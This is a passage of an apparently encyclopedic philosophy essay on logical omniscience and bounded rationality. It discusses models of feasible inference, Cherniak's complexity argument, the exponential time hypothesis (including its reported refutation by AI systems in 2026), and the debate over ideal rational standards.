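Cherniak's own condition avoids the problem because it never requires any particular inference, so Ana has no rule to apply ten times. He can also say that she is likely to make each step without saying that she is likely to make all of them. If she had a 95% chance of making each step, independently of the others, she would have about a 60% chance of reaching p₁₀. Over a hundred steps, her chance of reaching the end would be about 0.6%.

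These percentages are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments on people like Ana. Cherniak does not have to set a cut-off, but his condition requires only "some" of the feasible inferences. Without the psychology, it doesn't predict any particular step in the chain and is compatible with almost anything Ana does in this case.

### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper keep a precise limit, but they apply it to what an agent is able to infer, not what it already believes. They describe an agent by a set of inference rules R and the number n of steps it can easily perform. A logically competent agent is able to infer anything that follows from its beliefs in at most n steps. The test is whether it can immediately answer "yes" when asked about such a consequence.

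If n is 3, Ana can immediately answer questions about persons 1, 2 and 3, but there is no guarantee that she can do so for person 4. Her immediate answers are not guaranteed to extend along the whole chain, because p₃ becomes one of her beliefs only when she infers it. Steps also add up, so an agent that needs one step to reach p and two steps to reach "if p then q" needs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps to reach q.

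A questioner could still take Ana to the end of the chain by asking about persons 3, 6, 9 and 10 in turn. This result seems right, because people can follow a long proof if someone leads them through it, and each answer takes Ana time.

Bjerring and Skipper leave the number of steps, n, and the set of rules, R, open so that others can fit them to different agents. But the number of steps is meaningful only once the rules are specified. For an agent with a rule for following a chain of conditionals to its end, p₁₀ is one step away. An experienced logician may see at once something that a first-year student has to work out. The framework can represent this difference by giving the logician a larger n or a richer R, but it does not determine which.

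A conclusion within n steps can still take Ana a long time to reach, even when n is 2, because she does not know which steps to take. If she has 1,000 beliefs, there are 499,500 pairs to which she might apply a two-premise rule for the first step alone. Bjerring and Skipper assume that the agent finds the right steps.

### Counting assumptions

*Tractable Depth Bounded Logics and the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (D'Agostino, 2010) proposes another limit on inference, the number of nested assumptions a reasoner may make for the sake of argument. At depth 0, the reasoner may use only the information it actually has. It can infer q from "p or q" and "not p", for example. At depth 1, it may also suppose first that a sentence is true and then that it is false, and accept anything that follows in both cases. Depth 2 allows another such supposition inside the first, and so on. If the depth has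 no limit, the result is ordinary propositional logic.

Baldi and Hosni show that a reasoner at depth 0 cannot solve their version of the puzzle about Kate, because nothing it knows settles whether the person in the middle is married. A reasoner at depth 1 can solve it by supposing first that this person is married and then that they are not.

D'Agostino shows that at each fixed depth, a polynomial-time method can determine whether a conclusion follows, although the time required rises with the depth. If a problem contains 100 basic sentences, a simple search at depth 1 has 200 suppositions to try, because it can suppose each sentence true or false. At depth 2 there are 39,600 sequences of two suppositions, and at depth 5 about 290 billion sequences of five. The full truth table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lines.

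Ana's chain needs no suppositions. "If p₀ then p₁" means "not p₀, or p₁", so together with p₀ it gives p₁ at depth 0, and every later step works the same way. In D'Agostino's logic, she can therefore reach p₁₀ at depth 0. This does not restore full closure, because no amount of reasoning at depth 0 would solve the puzzle about Kate.

At greater depths the old problem returns if the reasoner can treat each result as new information and start counting nested suppositions from zero again. The standard axioms of propositional logic each combine at most three sentences, so three nested suppositions are enough to prove any of them. The reasoner can then derive every other truth of propositional logic by repeatedly inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", which requires no suppositions. The depth limit therefore has to apply to the whole argument from the reasoner's original information.

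Depth is less arbitrary than a count of steps because it depends less on which rules someone lists. But someone still has to choose the depth, and depth is a poor measure of how difficult an inference is for people. A chain with a million links is at depth 0, like Ana's, though no one could work through it in an afternoon. The turbine argument is also at depth 0, though Johnson-Laird calls it difficult.

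Baldi and Hosni extend the approach to degrees of belief. They construct a series of belief functions, each based on the logic of a fixed depth, that approach a probability function as the depth increases. At a limited depth, a person who knows nothing about a sentence can give it and its negation degrees of belief that do not add up to 1, which coherence would not allow.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

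Hoek objects that limits on rules and steps draw an arbitrary line between feasible and infeasible inferences. Such limits also account poorly for some obvious inferences. Anyone who believes that it is 8:30 pm believes that it is evening, but the two sentences share no logical form that would explain this.

He looks for a class of easy inferences that is safe to repeat. Conjunctions suggest that there is one. Ana can infer "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infer p from "p and q". However often she repeats the rule, she gets only parts of the sentence she already believed.

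Hoek extends this idea from sentences to questions. He treats every belief as an answer to a question, and a question as a division of the possibilities into cells, one for each complete answer. "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?", because a complete answer to the second question also answers the first. Hoek requires a person's view on a question to match their views on all of its parts. Someone who believes that it is 13 March must also believe that it is March. The requirement also applies from the parts to the whole. Someone who believes that Beth lives on Broad Street cannot be undecided between 22 Broad Street and 22 High Street when they consider her full address.

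A person may not believe a consequence of their beliefs if it involves a question that is new to them. In an example Hoek borrows from Robert Stalnaker, King William believed that England could avoid war with France. He did not believe that it could avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no idea what a nuclear war was and could not have raised the question. In another of Hoek's examples, Cob believes that Hob is five foot five and that Nob is five foot six, but he might have no belief about which of them is taller until he asks himself how tall the two of them are. Once he has a view on that larger question, he also believes that Nob is taller, because this is part of his answer.

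This account also explains why the puzzle about Kate is hard. None of the premises raises the question of whether she is married. Hoek distinguishes three obstacles to deduction. People may lack the concepts for a question, as William did. The question may be too big for them, such as how an entire city is laid out. Or they may not think of the right question, which Socrates supplies for the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*. A person who met Hoek's requirements and had a view on every question would be logically omniscient, but no finite person can have that many views.

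Ana's chain is a harder case for Hoek. "If p₀ then p₁" is naturally taken as a partial answer to the question whether persons 0 and 1 have heard the rumour. Her belief in p₀ also answers part of that question, so she has to combine the two answers and believe p₁. Whether person 1 has heard the rumour is also part of the next question, about persons 1 and 2, so she has to believe p₂ as well, and so on to p₁₀. Anyone who meets Hoek's requirements will therefore complete the whole chain, even if it has a million links. He thinks that ordinary people mostly meet his requirements, but nobody meets them for a chain that long.

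Hoek sharply separates the consequences that a minimally rational person must believe from those they may miss, and he does not have to choose a number to do so. But an observer has to know which question each belief answers. On Hoek's account, "Paul is going to Paris next week" expresses different beliefs depending on whether it answers the question of when he is going to Paris or where he is going next week. Hoek also acknowledges that adding new questions does not model every deduction. It leaves out proofs that temporarily assume something, such as a proof by contradiction.

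It can also be unclear whether someone has a view on a question at all. Suppose Ana is doing a Sudoku. She understands the question "Which digit goes in each empty square?", and she accepts the clues and the rules. If she had a view on that whole question, and it matched her views on the parts, she would already have the solution. So Hoek has to say that she can understand the question but have no view on it until she has solved the puzzle. This is reasonable, but it redescribes solving the Sudoku as forming a view, and psychologists would still have to measure how long that takes Ana.

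## Computational complexity and the limits of consistency checking

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the size of the problem, whether a person or a computer does the work. Cherniak (1984) applied it to rationality in *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic*, published in the Journal of Philosophy. "Universal acceptance" is the idea that every rational creature must accept a deductive system that is both sound and complete, meaning that it proves everything that follows from given premises and nothing else. Cherniak argued that a creature that used such a system for all its reasoning would be too slow to act.

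### A truth table for 138 sentences

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, a common estimate of the age of the universe at the time, it could not finish the truth table for beliefs involving only 138 logically independent propositions. That table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

Light crosses a proton, which is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide, in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. A computer that checks one line of the truth table in that time would check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ lines in 20 billion years (6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds). That is enough for 136 propositions, but less than a third of the lines needed for 138. The current estimate of the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit to 135. These corrections hardly matter, because each new proposition doubles the table. A computer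 a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more propositions.

| Reasoner | Time allowed | Lines checked | Largest complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one line a second | 70 years | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 31 propositions |
| Computer, a billion lines a second | 1 year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 54 propositions |
| Cherniak's computer | 20 billion years | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 136 propositions |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this example with 140 beliefs, and mistakenly puts the number of pairs to check at about 1.4 tredecillion (1.4 × 10⁴²). That figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of lines in the truth table. There are only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, and someone who checked one every ten seconds would finish in 27 hours. Checking pairs would not be enough anyway, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and still not all be true, as with "It will rain", "if it rains, the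 match will be off" and "the match will not be off".

The example makes sense only if Ana's beliefs combine 138 independent sentences using "and", "or", "not" and "if". If she just had 138 beliefs that had nothing to do with one another, she would know without a truth table that they were consistent.

Even then, the size of the table shows only how much work one crude method requires. Suppose the rumour from the earlier example goes round people numbered 1 to 138, and Ana believes that person 1 has heard it and that each person who hears it tells the next. The truth table has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, but she can follow the chain to person 138 in 137 steps. If she also believes that person 138 has not heard the rumour, the same 137 steps expose the contradiction.

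Cherniak argues that no method can quickly check every set of beliefs for consistency. The problem is NP-complete, so such a method exists only if P equals NP. His argument depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which was unproved in 1984 and still is.

### Fast methods that are sometimes wrong

If P does not equal NP, no method for propositional logic is sound, complete and fast on every input. Cherniak concluded that a rational creature may use heuristics, quick rules of thumb that sometimes lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Cherniak suggested that a finite creature may have to accept some shortcuts of this kind to reach conclusions in time, although many readers took such findings as evidence of irrationality.

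Complexity theory alone does not justify unsound methods, because a reasoner could give up completeness instead. They could use a fast, sound method where it settles the question and otherwise admit that they don't know. D'Agostino's depth-limited logics work this way. To defend a method that makes mistakes, Cherniak also has to consider the disadvantages of having no answer.

Suppose that in the time available, a cautious method answers 60 questions out of 100, all correctly, and a rough method answers all 100 and gets 95 right. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The cautious method scores 60 and the rough method scores 95 − 5c, so the rough method is better if c is less than 7. It is probably the right method for choosing a supermarket queue, but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat, where c is much larger.

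Programmers make the same trade deliberately. A common test for whether a large number is prime, which Michael Rabin developed from work by Gary Miller, uses a series of randomly chosen checks. A number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing 20 in a row is less than one in a trillion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polynomial-time test that never errs has existed since 2004, but cryptographic software generally still uses random checks because they are faster. A fallible method can therefore be the sensible choice even for a tractable problem.

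Programmers know the maximum probability that Rabin's primality test will err, but nobody has a comparable limit for judgements based on how easily examples come to mind. Perfect reasoning takes too long, so people need some shortcuts, but that does not show that the ones they use are good.

### Paradoxes as side effects

Cherniak extended this account to the semantic paradoxes, which are contradictions that arise from ordinary ideas about truth. Suppose Ana says, "The next thing the landlord says will be false," and the landlord replies, "What Ana just said is true." If Ana's statement is true, the landlord's is false, so Ana's is not true. If Ana's statement is false, the landlord's is true, so Ana's is true.

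People ordinarily infer freely from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and back. Cherniak treats this habit as a heuristic and the semantic paradoxes as its side effects. The habit is quick and almost never causes trouble, so a person who dropped it to avoid a rare contradiction would lose far more than they gained.

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke observed that whether a statement is paradoxical can depend on what other people happen to say, which helps Cherniak here. Ana's sentence is fine in itself, and it would have been plainly true or false if the landlord had said that the pub was closed. To use the habit safely, she would have to investigate every statement that hers refers to, and every statement that those refer to.

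But a reasoner with unlimited time who used the same imperfect rule about truth would also reach the contradiction, only faster, so a lack of time does not cause it. Cherniak's reading can explain why finite people reasonably keep the rule, but it does not provide a better one, which is what most philosophers who work on the paradoxes want.

### Does "feasible" mean polynomial time?

The argument so far assumes that any problem without a polynomial-time method is infeasible. This assumption is half of the *Cobham–Edmonds thesis*, which states that a problem is feasible if and only if some method solves it in polynomial time. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds developed the idea separately in the mid-1960s. The logical induction criterion likewise considers only traders whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time.

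Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, describes how Edmonds came to the idea. He had found a new method for the matching problem, which is to form as many pairs as possible when only some pairs are allowed. Listing every possible set of pairs takes exponential time, whereas Edmonds's method took about n⁴ steps. He had no accepted way to say why this was so much better, so he called such methods "good" and spent two pages explaining what he meant.

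A 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann shows why the distinction between polynomial and exponential time matters for reasoning. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses it to qualify the usual account of Church's theorem. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, but a finite reasoner can only use proofs short enough to read. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length, but there are about 2ⁿ of them if the symbols are 0s and 1s. Gödel asked whether a machine could do it in about n or n² steps. If so, mathematicians could set n so high that a failed search would leave no reason to think about the statement any further. If the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, Gödel's question becomes P versus NP.

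Aaronson, who counts Cherniak's work among the closest in spirit to his own essay, gives several reasons for treating polynomial time as the limit of feasible computation. Which problems can be solved in polynomial time hardly depends on which standard model of a computer theorists use or how they encode the input. A polynomial-time method that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. In practice, polynomial-time methods have usually been usable, while exponential-time ones have not.

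The third reason is based on experience and has exceptions. Aaronson compares a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For an input of size one billion, the exponential method takes about 22,000 steps, while the polynomial one takes a number of steps with 90,001 digits. The exponential method remains faster until n reaches about 31 trillion.

Combining quick methods can also produce one that is too slow to run. Suppose a method turns an input of size n into an output of size n² in n² steps. If a second such method then works on that output, the two together take about n⁴ steps. A series of ten takes about n¹⁰²⁴, which is 10²⁰⁴⁸ steps when n is 100. Each method is quick on a small input, and the whole series counts as polynomial, but nobody could ever run it. The rule that a rational agent must draw every one-step consequence fails in a similar way, because a long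 series of inferences can be hard even when each step is easy.

Edmonds did not want his definition to become a "rigid criterion". He pointed out that nobody knew whether the simplex method, a standard tool for planning problems such as how to divide a factory's materials among its products, was good in his sense. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which the method takes exponential time. Planners still use it because such inputs almost never come up.

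### Worst cases and single cases

Klee and Minty's result shows how much our assessment of a method depends on which inputs we consider. Complexity theorists normally measure a method by its worst case, the input of each size on which it takes longest. A problem may therefore be NP-complete even if most of the examples people encounter are easy.

SAT solvers are programs that test propositional sentences for consistency. A modern solver guesses the truth value of one variable at a time and works out what must follow. If the guesses lead to a contradiction, it records which of them clashed so that it never repeats that combination, then tries another. Engineers use solvers to check circuit designs with millions of variables, far too many for a truth table. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP even if SAT solvers worked well on the problems people care about.

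Solvers can also fail on problems that people find easy. Suppose 21 guests each need a separate room and the hotel has only 20. Anyone who can count knows that this is impossible. A solver that receives the problem as 420 separate sentences, one for each combination of guest and room, can take an enormous amount of time to prove it. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for problems of this kind, the style of proof that standard solvers rely on requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. The difficulty comes from the solver's method, since counting solves the problem at once.

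Nobody knows whether people's beliefs are more like a circuit design, the rumour chain or the hotel problem, so the worst-case result does not show that checking a typical person's beliefs takes exponential time. In any case, a person who can keep only a handful of items in mind, perhaps as few as four, will run into trouble long before exponential growth becomes the obstacle. The complexity argument adds most when applied to reasoners better than humans. It suggests that more memory and speed would help only up to a point, so the problem is not peculiar to human brains.

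A further difficulty is that complexity classes sort problems, and each problem is an infinite set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 400-digit numbers whose factors nobody knows. For any one of those numbers, there is a short program that prints the factors almost instantly, but nobody can write it. Similarly, for any particular set of beliefs, either a program that always prints "consistent" or one that always prints "inconsistent" gives the right answer in one step. Complexity theory excludes such programs by requiring a single method that works for every case.

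For the same reason, it doesn't measure how hard one inference is for one person. Ana can't excuse her four inconsistent beliefs about the match and the pub by saying that consistency checking is NP-complete, because her truth table has only eight lines. To judge whether she should have noticed the inconsistency, we need to know how people reason and how much time she had, which a feasibility ordering is supposed to describe.

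Complexity theory also leaves room for logical abilities that every rational creature shares. In *The Universality of Logic*, Evnine (2001) argues against Cherniak that such abilities exist, and notes that, apart from Biro and Ludwig, few others have explicitly argued against his position. If some abilities are universal, no feasibility ordering that ranks them as too hard can describe a rational creature. Inferring p from "p and q", for example, takes very little work, so this ability could be universal even if no creature can test every large set of beliefs for consistency.

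### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis*, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of the consistency problem in which every belief is an "or" statement with at most three parts, each a basic sentence or its negation. The hypothesis states that, for some number c greater than 0, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of basic sentences. It implies P ≠ NP, but it could be false even if P ≠ NP, because many rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

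Computer scientists already had exponential methods that were far faster than a truth table. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, a year after Cherniak's paper. It takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, multiplied by the length of the input. For 138 basic sentences, 1.618ⁿ is about 6.9 × 10²⁸. Cherniak's computer would need 62 billion years for the truth table but only four and a half days for that many steps, or about 12 years if the length of the input multiplied them by a thousand. With beliefs in this simple form, the computer would run out of time only when they involved nearly 200 basic sentences. The limit of 136 thus came partly from the choice of method, although any exponential method reaches a similar limit at a somewhat larger number of sentences.

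In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a method that an internal model had found on 16 October without human input. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's method takes time 2 to the power of roughly a constant times n log log n / √(log n), multiplied by a polynomial factor. The method also counts the ways of making all the "or" statements true.

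As n grows, that exponent becomes a tiny fraction of n, but very slowly. Even if the unstated constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be at least n for every n from 16 to 65,536. At 2⁶⁴ basic sentences, more than 10¹⁹, it would still be three quarters of n.

The method itself improves on exhaustive search only for inputs that are much larger still. For the version with the best bound, Szeider puts the threshold at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search up to 2 to the power of ten billion variables. So on the beliefs in Cherniak's example, the method that refuted the hypothesis does the same work as a truth table.

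Recht takes this as a sign that complexity theory has lost touch with the problems it was meant to help solve. That seems too harsh for a field that studies what computation can do in principle. But it is a fair warning to philosophers who base their account of feasible inference on complexity theory, because a major conjecture about the difficulty of logic turned out to be false and no person or computer could check any more beliefs than before.

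### P versus NP at the end of 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity, expects that P does not equal NP and that no human or machine will prove it in Fortnow's lifetime.

Aaronson is more hopeful about a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports lowering the probability of P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raising it to 96% in late November because Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. A day later, in a post that Basu and Sabin quote, Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

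A proof that P does not equal NP would turn Cherniak's main assumption into a theorem. It would not by itself show how large a set of beliefs must be before checking its consistency becomes impractical, because every polynomial-time method might fail only on inputs larger than anyone will meet. A proof that P equals NP might also change little, since the method could be too slow to use. Only a practical method would undermine Cherniak's argument about propositional logic, and Church's theorem would still rule out a general consistency test for first-order logic.

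### Consistency is easy without evidence

All these results concern *checking* beliefs, but it is easy to have consistent beliefs without checking them. Ana could toss a coin for each of 138 basic sentences, believing the sentence if the coin lands heads and its negation if it lands tails. The tosses would pick out one line of the truth table. If she also believed every sentence that is true on that line, her beliefs would be consistent and deductively closed in propositional logic. She could then quickly work out her view on any sentence built from the 138, but she would be wrong about roughly half of the basic sentences.

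Consistency takes so much work only when beliefs must also respect the evidence. Ana learns one thing from the forecast, another from the landlord and a third from the train timetable, and she has no guarantee that they are consistent. The complexity argument therefore counts against requiring her both to accept what her evidence supports and to make sure that the result contains no contradiction, but not against requiring consistency alone, which she could achieve by using the coin.

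For some ways of measuring closeness, getting close to full consistency is as hard as achieving it. This complicates the view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people should approximate the ideal, so that someone who checks more of their beliefs for consistency is a better reasoner. Suppose Ana's evidence consists of "or" statements that each have exactly three parts, involving three different basic sentences. If she tosses a coin to decide whether each basic sentence is true, each statement has a 7 in 8 chance of being true, because it is false only if all three parts are. On average, 7/8 of the statements will then be true. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even when all the statements can be true together.

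This too is a worst-case result. Ana can still improve her beliefs by removing the contradictions she finds, and nothing in complexity theory suggests that she shouldn't bother. But complexity theory alone doesn't settle whether the contradictions she could not have found make her irrational. Cherniak's argument that they don't depends on the further premise that rationality never requires more than a reasoner can do.

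## The case for keeping the ideal standard

"Ought implies can" is the premise that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, and Beth is standing nearby. She cannot lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. If beliefs work the same way, nobody ought to believe every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic, because nobody can.

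Defenders of the ideal accept the limits that Cherniak describes but deny that they change what perfect reasoning would be. On their view, someone who misses a very difficult consequence has an excellent excuse, but the need for an excuse shows that they fell short of the ideal.

### A standard that nobody meets

Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth. Smithies also denies that a creature needs any rationality to have beliefs. These positions are compatible because a standard for evaluating beliefs need not be a condition for having them.

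In outline, the argument that Smithies wants to answer runs as follows:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, people ought to be logically omniscient.
2. If they ought to be, they can be.
3. They cannot be.
4. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

Smithies accepts the third step but rejects the combination of the first two, because similar reasoning would excuse people who are plainly irrational. A patient with Capgras delusion may be unable to stop believing that an impostor has replaced his wife, but that does not make the belief rational.

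A minimalist can answer that most people could stop believing the delusion, and that the relevant limit is what human beings in general can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about exams. A teacher may reasonably set a standard for an A that most of the class cannot reach, but not one that requires a proof that 0 = 1. So the delusion shows that a standard can exceed one person's abilities, but Smithies needs to show that it can exceed those of human beings in general.

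In chess, a computer may find that a grandmaster threw away a forced win that no human could have seen. Her move was still a mistake by the standard of perfect play, though nobody would blame her for it. David Christensen, whom Smithies quotes, wrote in 2004 that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort".

Smithies therefore distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the thin sense, people ought to meet any standard that applies to them, whether or not they can. In the thick sense, they ought to do only what others could fairly hold them responsible for doing. The first premise is true only in the thin sense, and the second only in the thick sense.

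The two senses can lead to opposite verdicts. Christensen imagines proving a fairly complex theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. Someone then offers him a bet that wins a nickel if the proof is correct and loses a house if it isn't. If the proof is correct, a perfect reasoner would be certain of this and take the bet, but a person who knows how easily they make mistakes should refuse. Smithies accepts both verdicts. We can use the ideal to evaluate the person's confidence even if it isn't a sensible guide to whether they should take the bet.

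### Why logic and not everything else

Richard Foley raised an obvious difficulty for the ideal standard in 1993. If a standard of rationality can be out of reach, it might as well require knowledge of every empirical fact too. But nobody thinks Ana is irrational for not knowing whether it will rain.

Christensen replies with an example of two women, Kelly and Cherry. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is near her and that being near one is dangerous, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. According to Christensen, someone who eliminated every mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient but would still not know empirical facts such as where the bears were.

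Carr adds in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that a requirement to believe every truth would defeat itself. Suppose it will rain and Ana is uncertain whether it will. She would then have to believe both that it will rain and that she is uncertain about it. If she did, the second belief would be false.

These replies explain why ignorance of logic might differ from ignorance of bears, but they don't show that every gap in a person's logic is a failure of rationality. Kelly could have drawn her conclusion in a second, so Cherniak would criticise her too. Christensen treats missing a consequence a million steps away as the same kind of failure. A minimalist can say that Kelly's mistake was to miss something within her reach, and that someone who misses the distant consequence makes no such mistake.

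### Two kinds of idealisation

Another defence of the ideal compares it to the simplified models of physics. Without friction, a block on a 30-degree slope accelerates at about 4.9 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of friction of 0.1, it accelerates at about 4.05. The frictionless answer becomes more accurate as friction decreases. Perhaps philosophers can likewise start with an unlimited reasoner and add the limits later.

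Hooker's distinction shows when this works. The frictionless slope only simplifies a quantity, so an engineer can undo the simplification. Other idealisations remove structure that the theory needs. In a fluid with no viscosity, for example, a ball moving at a steady speed would meet no resistance. Air has very little viscosity, but it slows a ball considerably because a thin layer of air clings to the ball's surface and breaks away behind it. The theory without viscosity has no such layer, so a small correction to its answer will not produce the drag.

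Hooker thinks Cherniak's arguments make most sense if traditional theories of rationality are idealisations of this second kind. A perfect reasoner never has to choose a question, search its memory, decide when to stop or risk a shortcut. Cherniak's theory is largely about how creatures do these things, and the theory of a perfect reasoner has no part that one could adjust to describe these activities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a being with all its information immediately available would make inferences at all. Hooker concludes that philosophers must depart further from formal theories of rationality than Cherniak had in mind.

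Smithies thinks rationality requires logical omniscience, as a claim about what the best possible reasoning would be like. This view does not rely on the comparison with idealisations in science, which would not help it much. Ecologists, for example, use a model of predators and prey that treats population size as continuous, so it may predict 12.4 foxes. They know the assumption is false and ignore the error. If logical omniscience were an idealisation of that kind, it would be false that rationality requires it.

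Hooker's objection therefore counts against using the perfect reasoner as a first draft of a theory of human thought, but it does not rule out using the ideal to measure how well people reason. That measure is useful only if people who cannot reach the ideal are still better off when they get closer to it.

### Smaller losses

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

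Ana gives a probability of 0.40 to each of the sentences "the train will be late" and "the train will not be late", and her friend Ben gives each only 0.20. A bookie can make a Dutch book against either of them. Raising the stakes can make their guaranteed loss as large as the bookie likes, so one measure divides that loss by the total stakes. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, works through a case like Ben's. If both probabilities are x, and x is less than 0.5, the bookie pays 2x dollars for two $1 bets and collects $1. The guaranteed loss is (1 − 2x)/2 of the stakes.

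| | Probability of each sentence | Guaranteed loss on two $1 bets | Loss as a share of stakes | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.20 | 60 cents | 30% | 0.68 |
| Ana | 0.40 | 20 cents | 10% | 0.52 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

The last column shows the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the person's probabilities and the truth values, with 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Ana's score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whether or not the train is late. She does better than Ben on both measures, although neither of them is coherent. If Ben moved both his probabilities steadily towards 0.50, he would improve on both measures at every step.

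Konek objects that a smaller guaranteed loss doesn't always mean better decisions. Joshua knows that a certain coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he gives probability 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. He has to choose between two options:

- Option F pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails.
- Option G costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails.

Given the real chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. Joshua chooses G if he goes by his probability for heads, and F if he goes by his probability for tails. If he moves to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, no bookie can exploit him any more, but he will choose F whichever probability he uses. He should instead keep heads at 0.2 and raise tails to 0.8.

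Konek concludes that exposure to a Dutch book is a sign that something is wrong with a person's probabilities, but a poor measure of how well those probabilities guide action. He keeps Staffel's general strategy but replaces this measure. Staffel had not recommended the nearest coherent pair of probabilities to everyone, and her theory is meant for evaluating people's probabilities, not for advising people on how to revise them.

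### When a repair makes things worse

Joshua could at least become fully coherent. Someone who can repair only part of their beliefs faces what economists call the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not improve the outcome.

Suppose Ana gives probability 0.2 to each possible result of a match: a home win, a draw and an away win. On other occasions she has given 0.2 to "the visitors will lose" and 0.2 to "the home side will score more goals". Both mean a home win, but she has never thought about them together. If each bet pays at most $1, a bookie can be sure of winning at most 40 cents, by buying bets on the three results for 60 cents and collecting $1 whatever the result.

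Ana then notices that her three probabilities add up to only 0.6. She rates the home side highly, so she raises the home win to 0.6. Those three probabilities are now coherent, but the bookie can do the following:

1. He sells her a bet on a home win for 60 cents and buys "the visitors will lose" from her for 20 cents. The payouts cancel out, so she loses 40 cents.
2. He buys "the home side will score more goals", the draw and the away win from her for 60 cents, and collects $1. She loses another 40 cents.

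Her guaranteed loss has doubled to 80 cents. The largest loss he can guarantee as a share of the stakes has also risen, from about 13% to 20%. If she had instead raised her probabilities for all three results to one third, her guaranteed loss would have fallen to about 27 cents. She could not have worked this out from the three probabilities she was looking at. If the home side is that strong, 0.6 was a sensible figure, even though it made her easier to exploit.

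Distance from the ideal can also be a misleading measure of how well someone reasons. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences whose negations are theorems, all so complicated that a person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It is reasonable to give each sentence a probability of 0.5. Someone who guessed every answer correctly and was certain of each would match the ideal exactly, but would have reasoned badly. Smithies therefore measures closeness to the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind a person's probabilities. The lucky guesser does badly on this measure, as they should, but Smithies offers no numerical scale for good reasoning, so it is harder to say how much closer one person is than another.

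Carr agrees that the second-best state may not be the one closest to the best. In her view, ideal and ordinary evaluations use the same ranking but hold different limits fixed. For example, it is true that Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. It is also true that, given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Similarly, a person ought never to forget evidence, but once they have, their beliefs ought to fit what they remember.

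Carr's main argument for studying the ideal is that ordinary standards of rationality depend partly on convention, while the ideal does not. People generally excuse slow calculation and poor memory, but not an inflated opinion of one's own driving, although all three are common human limitations. If she is right, philosophers cannot fully explain rationality without the ideal. But the ideal would then leave open how to rank actual reasoners, who all fall short of it.

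### Logic as one obligation among several

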